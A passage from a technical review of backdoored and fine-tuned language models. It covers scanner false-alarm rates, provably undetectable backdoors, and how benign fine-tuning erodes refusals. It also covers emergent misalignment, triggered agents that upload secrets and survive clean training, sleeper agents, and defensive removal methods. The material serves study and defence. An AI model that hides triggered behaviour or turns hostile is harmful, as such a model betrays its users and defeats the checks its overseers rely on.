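| Backdoored | 100 | 88 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 88 of the 10,087 alarms are correct, or about 0.9%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 11,000. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, the researchers would need to scan about 34,000 clean models without a false alarm.

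In this example, passing the scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 80,000, but only for the kind of backdoor the scanner can find. Passing may barely change the chance of a backdoor triggered by a broad topic.

False alarms are easier to rule out when the scanner supplies something to check. For Llama-2-13b-chat, the suspicious string was "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", which made the model's answers unusually alike. A person could try the phrase and read the answers in a few minutes. A bare label is harder to act on. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner correctly labelled three backdoored models "backdoored" but labelled all five clean ones "suspicious", so a company that investigated every flagged model would have investigated all eight.

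### Backdoors that no test can find

Better scanners can't solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

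They proved two main results, which differ in what the tester can see:

- **The tester can only send inputs and read outputs.** The attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. Without the key, finding even one input on which the original and altered models differ would be computationally infeasible. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
- **The tester can see everything, including the weights and training data.** The attacker can still hide a backdoor in certain simple models by choosing the supposedly random numbers used in training. For models that use random Fourier features, the proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE) is hard. For a type of network with one hidden layer, it assumes the same of a problem called sparse PCA.

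The Fourier case is short enough to follow. The model turns an input x into many features of the form cos(2π(g·x + b)), where g is a list of random numbers, and bases its decision on their weighted sum. The attacker picks a secret key k and chooses each g so that g·k is very close to a whole number plus ½. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn:

cos(2π(g·(x + k) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b))

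Every feature changes sign, so the decision reverses. To detect this, a tester would have to notice that the numbers in g, which look random, fall into evenly spaced bands along one secret direction. The CLWE assumption is that no efficient algorithm can find these bands. Researchers have good reason to believe it, because such an algorithm would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers think are hard even for quantum computers.

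In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built such a backdoor with two ordinary Python libraries and found no difference between clean and backdoored models in statistical tests. These results are consistent with the theory but can't prove it, since a better test might find a difference. The proof of undetectability still depends on the hardness assumption.

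The backdoors people actually put into language models may still be detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved their results for classifiers, and the version that holds even when someone inspects the weights covers only simple models whose random numbers the attacker controls. It also relies on adding a small amount to a numerical input, which has no direct equivalent in text. Their paper suggests that someone with the weights could probably detect backdoors made by poisoning training data. Microsoft's scanner found most of the poisoned models in its tests, which is consistent with that.

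Later work has narrowed the gap, according to Khilar's summary. Researchers have extended the theory to pretrained image models and to a class of deep networks. Another paper argues that a tester with the weights can reconstruct any backdoor a model can learn from poisoned examples. If that is correct, the most dangerous attacker is someone who builds the weights directly, such as a dishonest model maker, rather than someone who slips documents into a dataset.

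Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead of the finished model. A client could supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the company had followed the agreed procedure. This could help a bank that commissions a model, but not someone who downloads an existing one.

### Backdoors in public models

Hugging Face hosts backdoored language models that researchers uploaded. Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded two, both with "backdoor" in their names. Zhao and colleagues cite PoisonGPT, an altered model that the company Mithril Security hid on the site to show that a model could spread false news.

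The detection studies by Bullwinkel, Haselhorst, Khilar and their colleagues measured success on models that researchers had deliberately altered. None of them reports finding a covert, malicious backdoor in the weights of a public language model, but they did not survey the hub, so they don't show how common such backdoors are. The 13 "clean" models in Microsoft's test were clean only as far as anyone knew. A failure to find cryptographic backdoors would not show that none exist, because they are designed so that inspection can't reveal them.

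The closest thing to a discovery was a sign of censorship in Alibaba's ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When Haselhorst and colleagues tested the model, prompts about politically sensitive topics in China ranked first among 518 groups of prompts. A similar test of a DeepSeek model gave a much weaker signal. The Qwen result points to something the model learned after pretraining, but the researchers say their comparison can't establish whether anyone intended it.

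## Choosing a fine-tuning method and measuring its effect on safety

A developer who has accepted a base model must decide which weights to train and what kind of feedback to train them on. These choices determine the cost and much of the quality of the result. Fine-tuning can also weaken the base model's safety training, even when the new data contain nothing harmful.

### Full fine-tuning, adapters and quantized bases

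Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and its main cost is memory. With Adam, the most common optimizer (the procedure that decides how far to move each weight), training typically takes 16 bytes per parameter. The weight takes 2 bytes, its gradient 2, a more precise copy of the weight 4, and two running averages that Adam keeps 8. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs

16 bytes × 7 × 10⁹ = 112 GB

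That figure excludes the activations, which training also stores for the backward pass. Running the same model needs only about 14 GB.

LoRA leaves the original weight matrix W fixed and trains a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, then B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The number r is the adapter's rank. At rank 16, A and B together hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. But the correction can then change the layer's output in only 16 independent directions. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the base model when training begins. The constant α scales the correction. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, dividing by r keeps the best learning rate, or step size, about the same whatever the rank.

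LoRA reduces computation less than it reduces memory use. Training normally takes 6 operations per weight per token, 2 of which calculate how to change the weight. LoRA skips those 2 for the frozen weights, which leaves 4. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines experiments, likewise puts LoRA's compute at about 67% of full fine-tuning's.

Developers can save more memory with QLoRA, which stores the frozen base in 4 bits and trains the adapter at normal precision. The software converts each block of weights back to higher precision as needed. The adapter learns to correct the 4-bit model, so the developer should test the adapter on the version of the base that users will get.

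| Method | Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model, before activations | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 112 GB | Very large datasets, or training that resembles more pretraining |
| LoRA on a 16-bit base | about 15 GB | Small and medium datasets, or many versions of one base |
| LoRA on a 4-bit base | about 4.5 GB | A single consumer graphics card, or cheap trial runs |

Adapters are also convenient to run, because one server can keep a single copy of the base model in memory and apply a different adapter for each customer.

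### How much quality an adapter gives up

On ordinary business tasks, LoRA seems to perform almost as well as full fine-tuning. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on datasets from four customers. They measured how well the models predicted held-out examples. Full fine-tuning matched or beat LoRA in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement.

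Each run used 5,000 examples that a model had drafted and revised until they passed the customer's own evaluation. Such examples are probably easier for an adapter to learn than a new language. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning until the dataset exceeds the adapter's capacity, after which it learns more slowly. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites an earlier comparison on Llama 2 7B in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 performed worse than full fine-tuning. Rank 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining.

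Some of LoRA's poor results come from poor settings:

- **Layers.** Early users often adapted only the attention layers. Thinking Machines got clearly better results from the other large matrices in each block, even with about the same number of trained parameters, and recommends adapting all layers.
- **Learning rate.** O'Neill and colleagues found the best rate to be about 0.001 for LoRA and 0.00003 for full fine-tuning, a ratio of 33. Thinking Machines puts the ratio at 10. Either way, a rate copied from a full fine-tuning recipe is much too low for an adapter. A rate of 0.003 was too high for some models, and Llama 3.1 8B ended up no better than its base in 16 runs.
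- **Rank and passes.** Ranks above 64 brought no further gain in O'Neill and colleagues' tests, and rank 32 was almost as good. After about two passes over the data, the models got no better at the task and worse at following general instructions.

Published models that were fine-tuned with different methods may also differ in other ways, so comparisons between them need care. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) reports a word error rate of 25.6% for a fully fine-tuned speech model and 26.3% for the best adapter. However, the full run made two passes over 1,367 hours of speech, while the adapter run made about one pass over 675 hours, so the extra data could explain the whole difference.

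### Preference training and reinforcement learning

SFT works well when someone can write the right answer. For tone or helpfulness, it is often easier to say which of two answers is better. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, describe direct preference optimization (DPO) as a popular way to train on such pairs, because it needs no separate model to score the answers. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the loss is

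loss = −log σ(β[log(p(y₊|x) ÷ p₀(y₊|x)) − log(p(y₋|x) ÷ p₀(y₋|x))])

p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under the starting model, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when training raises the preferred answer's probability, relative to the starting model, by more than the rejected answer's. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

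Reinforcement learning (RL) suits tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics or code. It usually comes after SFT, because it can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows occasionally. Adapters suit RL particularly well. Thinking Machines matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems using rank-1 adapters, and attributes this to how little information RL supplies. Ten thousand problems with 32 attempts each, marked right or wrong, give at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a similar result for training on human feedback, with much lower memory use.

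RL may also disturb the base model less than SFT does. Two 2026 studies cited in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) found that it changes the model's internal representations less. Safety training may still be lost, since a small internal change can have a large effect on behaviour.

### How harmless data weaken refusals

Companies train their chat models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a crime. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that later training can easily undo this. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that training on ten adversarial examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to compromise the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi, Zeng and colleagues also found that even training on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary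 collections of instructions and answers, made GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat give more harmful answers.

Newer models have the same weakness. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, trained LoRA adapters on four models for one pass over harmless data, then measured the average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful prompts. It fell in 15 of 16 cases. The table gives the change in percentage points:

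| Base model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fine-tuning on the same kind of coding data removed most of Llama 3.2 3B's refusals but barely changed Qwen3 4B's, so a developer can't predict the loss of refusals from the subject of the data. These are single runs on small models from 2024 and 2025, and repeating them would change the exact figures.

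Fine-tuning on real customer data can also make models less safe. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* fine-tuned models on 5,000 pairs of messages from a booking-support service. On average across the models, clear refusals of harmful requests fell from 42.6% to single digits, and the decline was largest when the messages contained personal information. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* translated harmless data into nine languages and found that compliance with harmful requests rose as much as four-fold, depending on both the training language and the test language.

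Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. Taraghi and colleagues tested 235 variants of four models and found that safety improved slightly for Qwen2.5 7B and declined most for Gemma 7B. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared published medical models with their base models and found UltraMedical safer but Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe less safe. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models and found that many improved on one safety test while getting worse on another.

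Fine-tuning may reduce safety because the model forgets its safety training as it learns something new. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether the content of the training data matters or only the act of training. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the human-written answers with ones from the Llama model they were about to train. Training the model on its own answers did far less harm than training it on the human ones. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from what is new to the model in the data, whether content or format.

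Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, offer a more specific account. Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless requests because the requests resemble harmful ones. Fine-tuning on such requests paired with helpful answers teaches the model to answer them instead of refusing. The model may learn a narrow lesson ("answer this kind of question") or a general one ("refuse less"), and only the general one carries over to harmful requests.

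In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, a Llama model refused 91% of the prompts in one harmless dataset and 94% of those in another before fine-tuning. After training, it failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests in the first case but only 5% in the second, where a narrow rule was enough to fit the data. The share of training prompts that the base model refuses can therefore warn of a loss of safety, but it is a poor predictor of how large the loss will be. Wang and colleagues also found that ordinary harmless data had only a modest effect in their setting, so their account may not explain the large drops that Seth and colleagues measured.

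The model may still represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests after it stops refusing. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can still distinguish the two using the model's activations. If fine-tuning mostly weakens the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, restoring refusals should take much less work than teaching them from scratch.

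### Emergent misalignment

A model that has lost some refusals still needs a harmful request before it does anything wrong, but training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly even in answer to innocent questions. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws that the assistant did not mention. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code for a security class, so the flawed code alone did not cause it.

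This matters to honest developers because a dataset can contain bad behaviour by accident. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same spread of bad behaviour after training on incorrect answers in several other fields and after reinforcement learning.

The leading explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. An assistant that secretly inserts security flaws resembles a malicious character, so training on its answers strengthens that whole character. *Persona Features* identified a "toxic persona" feature in the model's activations. Amplifying the feature made the model more misaligned, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment.

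In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this account on four open-weight models. They compared each model before and after training using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate features. Harmful training amplified features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Amplifying a single feature in an aligned model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in a misaligned model restored almost normal behavior. The researchers then searched a million documents from a public pretraining dataset for text that activated these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

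These experiments show that the features can cause the behaviour, but they don't rule out other causes. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona account doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether it explains all of the model's behaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that training may instead damage the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. To separate the two explanations, it proposes training on harmful data while forcing the model to keep answering questionnaires as each character did before. If the assistant still turns harmful, the collapse is not necessary for misalignment.

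Attempts to repair misaligned models have also had mixed results. *Persona Features* found that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data reversed the misalignment, even when the data was unrelated to safety. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), retraining a model that handles images on harmless data recovered only part of its original behaviour. Removing bad examples before training is therefore better than relying on later repair.

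### Comparing published models with their parents

Laboratory experiments don't show what happens to the models people download. Chen and colleagues tested 75 popular models from Hugging Face alongside their parent models. One of their measures was how often prompt injection succeeded, meaning that the model followed instructions contained in text it was only meant to process, such as an email it should summarise. They ran 4,900 prompt injection tests on each model and also gave it 520 requests for harmful content.

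| Type of fine-tuning | Pairs | Median change in prompt-injection success | Range | Median change in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 19 | +0.22 | +0.16 to +0.36 | −0.03 |
| Adapter | 16 | 0.00 | −0.08 to +0.03 | −0.04 |
| Other or unclear | 40 | +0.11 | not stated | −0.02 |

A rise of 0.22 means that 22 more attacks in every hundred succeeded. Chen and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer adapters when safety and stability matter most. The large difference in prompt injection doesn't show that adapters caused less harm, because the researchers chose the pairs by popularity, and the two groups could differ in base models, data, length of training and purpose.

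The purpose of the fine-tuning could matter a great deal. Someone who trains all the weights may be turning a raw pretrained model into an assistant, which teaches it to follow instructions, including those an attacker has hidden in an email. Someone who publishes an adapter may only want a different writing style, and an adapter that changes the model very little will not change its risks much either. Median harmful compliance was almost the same for fully fine-tuned models and adapters.

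Seth and colleagues' results are direct evidence against assuming that adapters are safe, because all 16 of their runs used LoRA. They measured refusals, not prompt injection, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Taraghi and colleagues compared several methods on the same models and data and found LoRA generally safer than methods that train only a set of artificial prompt tokens, but they had no fully fine-tuned models for comparison. A fair test of LoRA against full fine-tuning would train the same base model on the same data with each method until the resulting models performed equally well on the task, repeat each run with several random seeds, and then compare their safety.

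### Testing before and after

Published safety scores for a base model are no substitute for testing it again, since small differences in prompts or settings change the result. A developer can measure the effect of fine-tuning as follows:

1. Before training, choose the tests and write down the largest acceptable change in each.
2. Run the tests on the base with the chat template, system prompt and numerical precision planned for the finished product.
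3. Fine-tune, then run the same tests with the same settings and the same judge on the exact files that users will get.
4. Compare the results test by test, and read a sample of the answers.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 after any further change to the model.

The tests should cover harmful requests, prompt injection, misuse specific to the product, and the task itself. They should also include harmless requests that sound alarming, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones. The tests should be in the languages users write in, such as Spanish and Hindi.

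A single average is not enough to measure a fine-tuned model's safety. Seth and colleagues found that, after medical training, one model refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in one benchmark and 22.1% in another. They also trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but it refused none of the prompts that invited unfair lending, and 96% of its answers to them justified decisions by characteristics such as sex or religion.

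The base model had already done badly on the lending prompts, refusing only 8.3% of them. A limit on the change in refusal rate would have allowed a fall of eight points, even though neither model was fit for the job. Developers therefore need a minimum acceptable score for each test as well as a limit on the change.

The number of prompts determines how small a change the tests can detect. Suppose a model refuses a share R₀ of n harmful prompts before training and R₁ afterwards, and the developer will accept a fall of at most L. A cautious rule accepts the model only if

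R₁ − R₀ − 1.96 × √(R₀(1 − R₀)/n + R₁(1 − R₁)/n) > −L

The square root is the standard error of the difference, and 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin. SORRY-Bench, the benchmark Fraser and colleagues used, has 440 prompts. If refusals fall from 85% to 83% on 440 prompts, the margin is 4.8 points and the true fall could be as large as 6.8, so the model fails a limit of 5 points. With 2,000 prompts and the same scores, the margin shrinks to 2.3 points and the model passes. (The rule treats the two sets of answers as independent. Comparing them prompt by prompt usually gives a smaller margin.)

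Safety results also vary randomly between training runs. Fraser and colleagues trained five copies of each model with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, one copy complied with 73% of the harmful requests and another with 82%. A good result for one copy doesn't show that another is safe, so the developer has to test each model that goes into service. The judge can also be wrong. SORRY-Bench's automatic judge agreed well but not perfectly with human reviewers (Cohen's kappa of 0.81), which is why step 4 includes reading some answers.

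Two industry developers told Chen and colleagues that benchmarks cost too much for most users of these models to test thoroughly. But a basic comparison takes little computation. Answering 440 prompts at 500 tokens each takes less than a hundredth of the computation of fine-tuning on 10 million tokens. Building good tests for a particular business takes more effort, and no public benchmark can replace them.

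Finally, developers should compare the fine-tuned model with the original maker's model as well as its immediate parent. If five developers in a row each accept a five-point drop in safety score, the last model can be 25 points below the first. Someone may also have deliberately removed the parent's safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. A model fine-tuned from one of these could show no decline from its parent and still comply with almost any request.

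### What repairs achieve and cost

The protections that take the least effort are changes to the training data and training time. Fraser and colleagues' result suggests training on the base model's own answers wherever they are good enough, though this can't teach the model anything new. They also found that compliance with harmful requests stayed high or kept rising with further passes over the data, so stopping early doesn't reduce safety and may improve it.

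Seth and colleagues compared three ways of restoring refusals. Task Arithmetic edits the finished model without further training. It takes two reference models, one with extra safety training and one without, and adds the difference between their weights:

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + α × (safety-trained weights − base weights)

The number α sets the strength of the repair. SafeGrad repeats the fine-tuning from the start and removes the part of each update that conflicts with safety. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the finished model away from a set of harmful answers. The table gives the average refusal rates:

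| Model and training data | Original | Fine-tuned | Task Arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Task Arithmetic takes seconds but needs compatible reference models, and it only partly repaired the worst cases. SafeGrad takes hours and needs the original training data, so it doesn't help someone who downloaded a model that another developer fine-tuned. NPO needs examples of the harm to avoid, and other researchers have brought back "unlearned" behaviour with light fine-tuning.

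Several of the repaired models refused more often than the original, with refusal rates as high as 99.1%, compared with 78.1% for the original. That may be an improvement, or the models may have become too quick to refuse. The average doesn't show which, because it leaves out harmless requests.

A repair can also make the model worse at its main task. Seth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and its refusal rate on one benchmark fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. At full strength, the repair method Task Arithmetic lowered the refusal rate further, to 13.5%, and cut the medical exam score from about 51% to 20.7%. A milder setting raised the refusal rate to 72.0% with almost no loss of medical accuracy. SafeMerge, which adjusts selected layers, reached the same refusal rate in 4.3 seconds and raised the medical score slightly.

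Developers who can't change the weights can sometimes adjust the activations while the model runs, but they must do this for every request. For the credit-risk assistant, combining weight repair with activation adjustments raised general refusals to 97.5%. Refusals of unfair-lending prompts only returned to the base model's 8.3%, and 83% of answers still contained biased justifications, compared with 67% before fine-tuning.

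Seven of the methods that change the training process did little better than ordinary fine-tuning and did not carry over to other model families. One weight repair reduced a model's score on school mathematics to zero. All of these results come from single runs. Seth and colleagues did not test whether the repairs last through another round of fine-tuning, so the safeguards may weaken again if a developer retrains a repaired model.

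## What a fine-tuned model still inherits from its base

Training on clean data often weakens a backdoor inherited from the base model, but in the main published tests it did not reliably remove one, even though ordinary fine-tuning can erode a model's refusals. A fine-tuned model can also share its base's weakness to particular attacks, and a base that someone has tampered with can expose the private data a developer fine-tunes it on.

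### Backdoors after clean training

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor through the two stages that companies often use to build a coding agent, supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Cursor, for example, used both stages, after some further pretraining, to make Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5. The researchers trained three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, to upload a file of passwords and keys to an attacker whenever a certain comment appeared in the code they were working on.

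They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would. The SFT data were 5,000 recordings of an agent successfully fixing software bugs, and the RL stage rewarded the model for fixing others. To see whether the backdoor had survived, they put the trigger into 100 unfinished coding sessions and let the model continue each session once:

| Model | Attack success before the developer's training | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
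|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

None of the models uploaded the file in 100 matching sessions without the trigger.

Even a rate of 7% is dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 52% of the time, or 89% of the time if the chance were 20%. An attacker who prepares the model for later training can raise the survival rate on the 7B model to about 75%.

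With only 100 sessions per test, the true rate for the 7B model could be anywhere from about 13% to 29%, and the one-point changes during RL are too small to distinguish from chance. But RL may sometimes strengthen a backdoor. In an earlier experiment, where the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped, the backdoor's success rate on the 7B model rose from 51% to 70% during RL when the trigger came as early as possible in the session. Chance doesn't easily explain an increase that large, but Zhan and colleagues don't know what caused it or whether it would happen again. SFT also weakened the backdoor less in that experiment, leaving success rates of 40% on the 7B model and 49% on the 3B model in the main test.

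These results don't rule out using RL to remove a backdoor. The RL stage used a learning rate a hundred times smaller than the SFT stage and ran for 150 steps instead of 3,000, so it probably changed the weights much less. A longer run or a higher learning rate might have had a larger effect.

The 30B result has a different weakness. Planting the backdoor cut that model's score on SWE-bench Lite from 101 to 20 of 300 real software problems solved, and the developer's training did not repair the damage. A developer who compared the model with Alibaba's original would have known something was wrong.

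### Why unrelated training leaves a backdoor in place

If the trigger never appears in the fine-tuning examples, the model's response to it doesn't affect the training score. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't penalize a model that would upload the passwords when triggered.

SFT still weakens the backdoor because the backdoor and the model's ordinary work share many of the same weights. Training the model to fix bugs better changes those weights, which can disturb the backdoor by accident. Once the model fits the training examples well, the changes become smaller and disturb the backdoor less.

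A further test on the 7B model fits this account. Another 3,100 steps on the same 5,000 recordings reduced attack success only from 20% to 17%, and it stayed at 16% in a continuation on the same data. When Zhan and colleagues switched to 4,871 recordings the model had not seen, success fell to 2% after 3,100 steps. New data may therefore remove more of a backdoor than repeated passes over old data. But the new recordings were of failed attempts to fix bugs, which could have changed the result, and the test did not establish that the model still performed its task well.

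### Why survival rates differ between experiments

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor by adding poisoned documents to the pretraining data, at 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. They then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's script. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, planted one in models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The trigger was an everyday object, such as a blue mug, in the robot's view.

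| Experiment | Clean training after the backdoor | What counts as success | Final attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | SFT and RL | The model produces the attacker's command in a single try | 7% to 20% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4B model | SFT, DPO and RL | The model produces the attacker's command in at least one of 32 tries | 10.5% or 92.7%, depending on the trigger |
| Zhou and colleagues, simulated tasks | Fine-tuning on new robot tasks | The robot fails at tasks it can otherwise do | 10.8%, 42.2% or 95.3%, depending on where the backdoor is |

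Much of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted. A 92.7% success rate over 32 tries could mean a single-try rate as low as 8%, so the table does not show that backdoors from pretraining last longer than those added by fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues' measure is also easier to satisfy because a robot can fail at a task in many ways, while a coding agent must produce one particular command. On a real robot arm, their backdoor succeeded 79.8% of the time, but even the normal model completed only 29.3% of those tasks.

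The trigger made a large difference in the pretraining experiment. The 92.7% figure is for file paths that could appear in a user's own request, and the 10.5% figure is for a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The form of the poisoned documents also mattered. With the same file-path trigger but a different form of document, the 4B model ended at 3.2%.

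With the file-path trigger, the final rate rose with model size, from 13.1% for the 0.6B model to 51.9% for the 1.7B model and 92.7% for the 4B model. Hu and colleagues expect larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, though they could not afford to test any. In a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts.

Clean fine-tuning made this backdoor more effective. It rarely worked right after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used to instruct an agent. After SFT taught the model that format, the file-path trigger's success rate reached 92.0%, and DPO and RL left that rate almost unchanged. A developer who had tested only the base model would have found very little, so the finished agent needs its own test.

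In the robot experiment, the backdoor's survival depended on which parts of the network held it. It survived most often in the parts that users' fine-tuning barely changes, less often when spread through the whole model, and least often in the parts that change most. Developers who update only some of a model's weights therefore can't expect the training to remove a backdoor from the rest. Resetting a fifth of the model's modules also did little, leaving the backdoor with a 90.4% success rate.

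The best-known earlier result is from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which tested safety training rather than training for a new job. Its models inserted security flaws into code when a trigger was present. According to Zhan and colleagues' summary, this behaviour remained active after RL that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. *Sleeper Agents* also tested adversarial training, which deliberately provokes bad behaviour and trains against it, and found that it may teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Safety training has the same limitation as training on software bugs if its prompts never contain the trigger.

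### Removing a backdoor that nobody has found

A defender who knows a backdoor's trigger can test whether the backdoor has been removed. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) studies this case, in which the defender includes the trigger in prompts and checks that the repaired model answers as though the trigger were absent. Someone who has downloaded a base model usually can't run this test because they don't know the trigger.

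Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested an indirect method. The defender deliberately adds a second backdoor, with a known trigger, and then trains the model to drop it, hoping that the unknown backdoor will disappear as well. Each experiment used Qwen3-8B and had up to three steps:

1. **Plant the "unknown" backdoor.** The researchers trained the model to do something harmful, such as transferring money, when it met a trigger such as a particular user location. These backdoors worked almost every time.
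2. **Plant a known backdoor.** They trained the model on a different trigger and a different action, without using anything a real defender would not know.
3. **Unlearn the known backdoor.** They trained the model on examples that contained the known trigger but showed normal behaviour.

Step 2 alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors in 115 experiments. About 15% survived fully and 10% partly. In the remaining cases, about 19%, the original trigger set off the action that the defender had planted. A defender who stopped after this step could leave the model with two working triggers for the same action.

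Step 3 removed nearly all the remaining backdoors. The original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs that included this step. Teaching the model to carry on with the user's task worked more often (21 of 22 runs) than teaching it to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action (14 of 18). The defender's own backdoor still worked 1–2% of the time in three runs, which is a good reason to give it a harmless action.

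A trigger may still affect a model's internal activations after it stops changing the model's output. Huang and colleagues examined one repaired model with a tool that shows which words the activations favour at each layer. The model answered normally when given the original trigger, but words connected with the backdoor still ranked among the top ten candidates at some layers. Later training might conceivably reconnect those activations to a harmful action.

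Attackers can also plant several backdoors in the same model. When a model had two to four backdoors, step 2 erased only about 36% of them. Adding and then unlearning the defender's own backdoor still brought the original ones below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

These experiments used one model and one set of simulated tasks. The planted backdoors were also unusual because they made the model output a set phrase announcing the trigger, such as "Magic location detected!", before it acted. A real attacker would have no reason to include this phrase, and it could make the backdoors easier to overwrite. When both triggers were of the same type, and so shared a phrase, the original backdoor never survived step 2 intact. Huang and colleagues also did not test the method on backdoors designed to survive later training.

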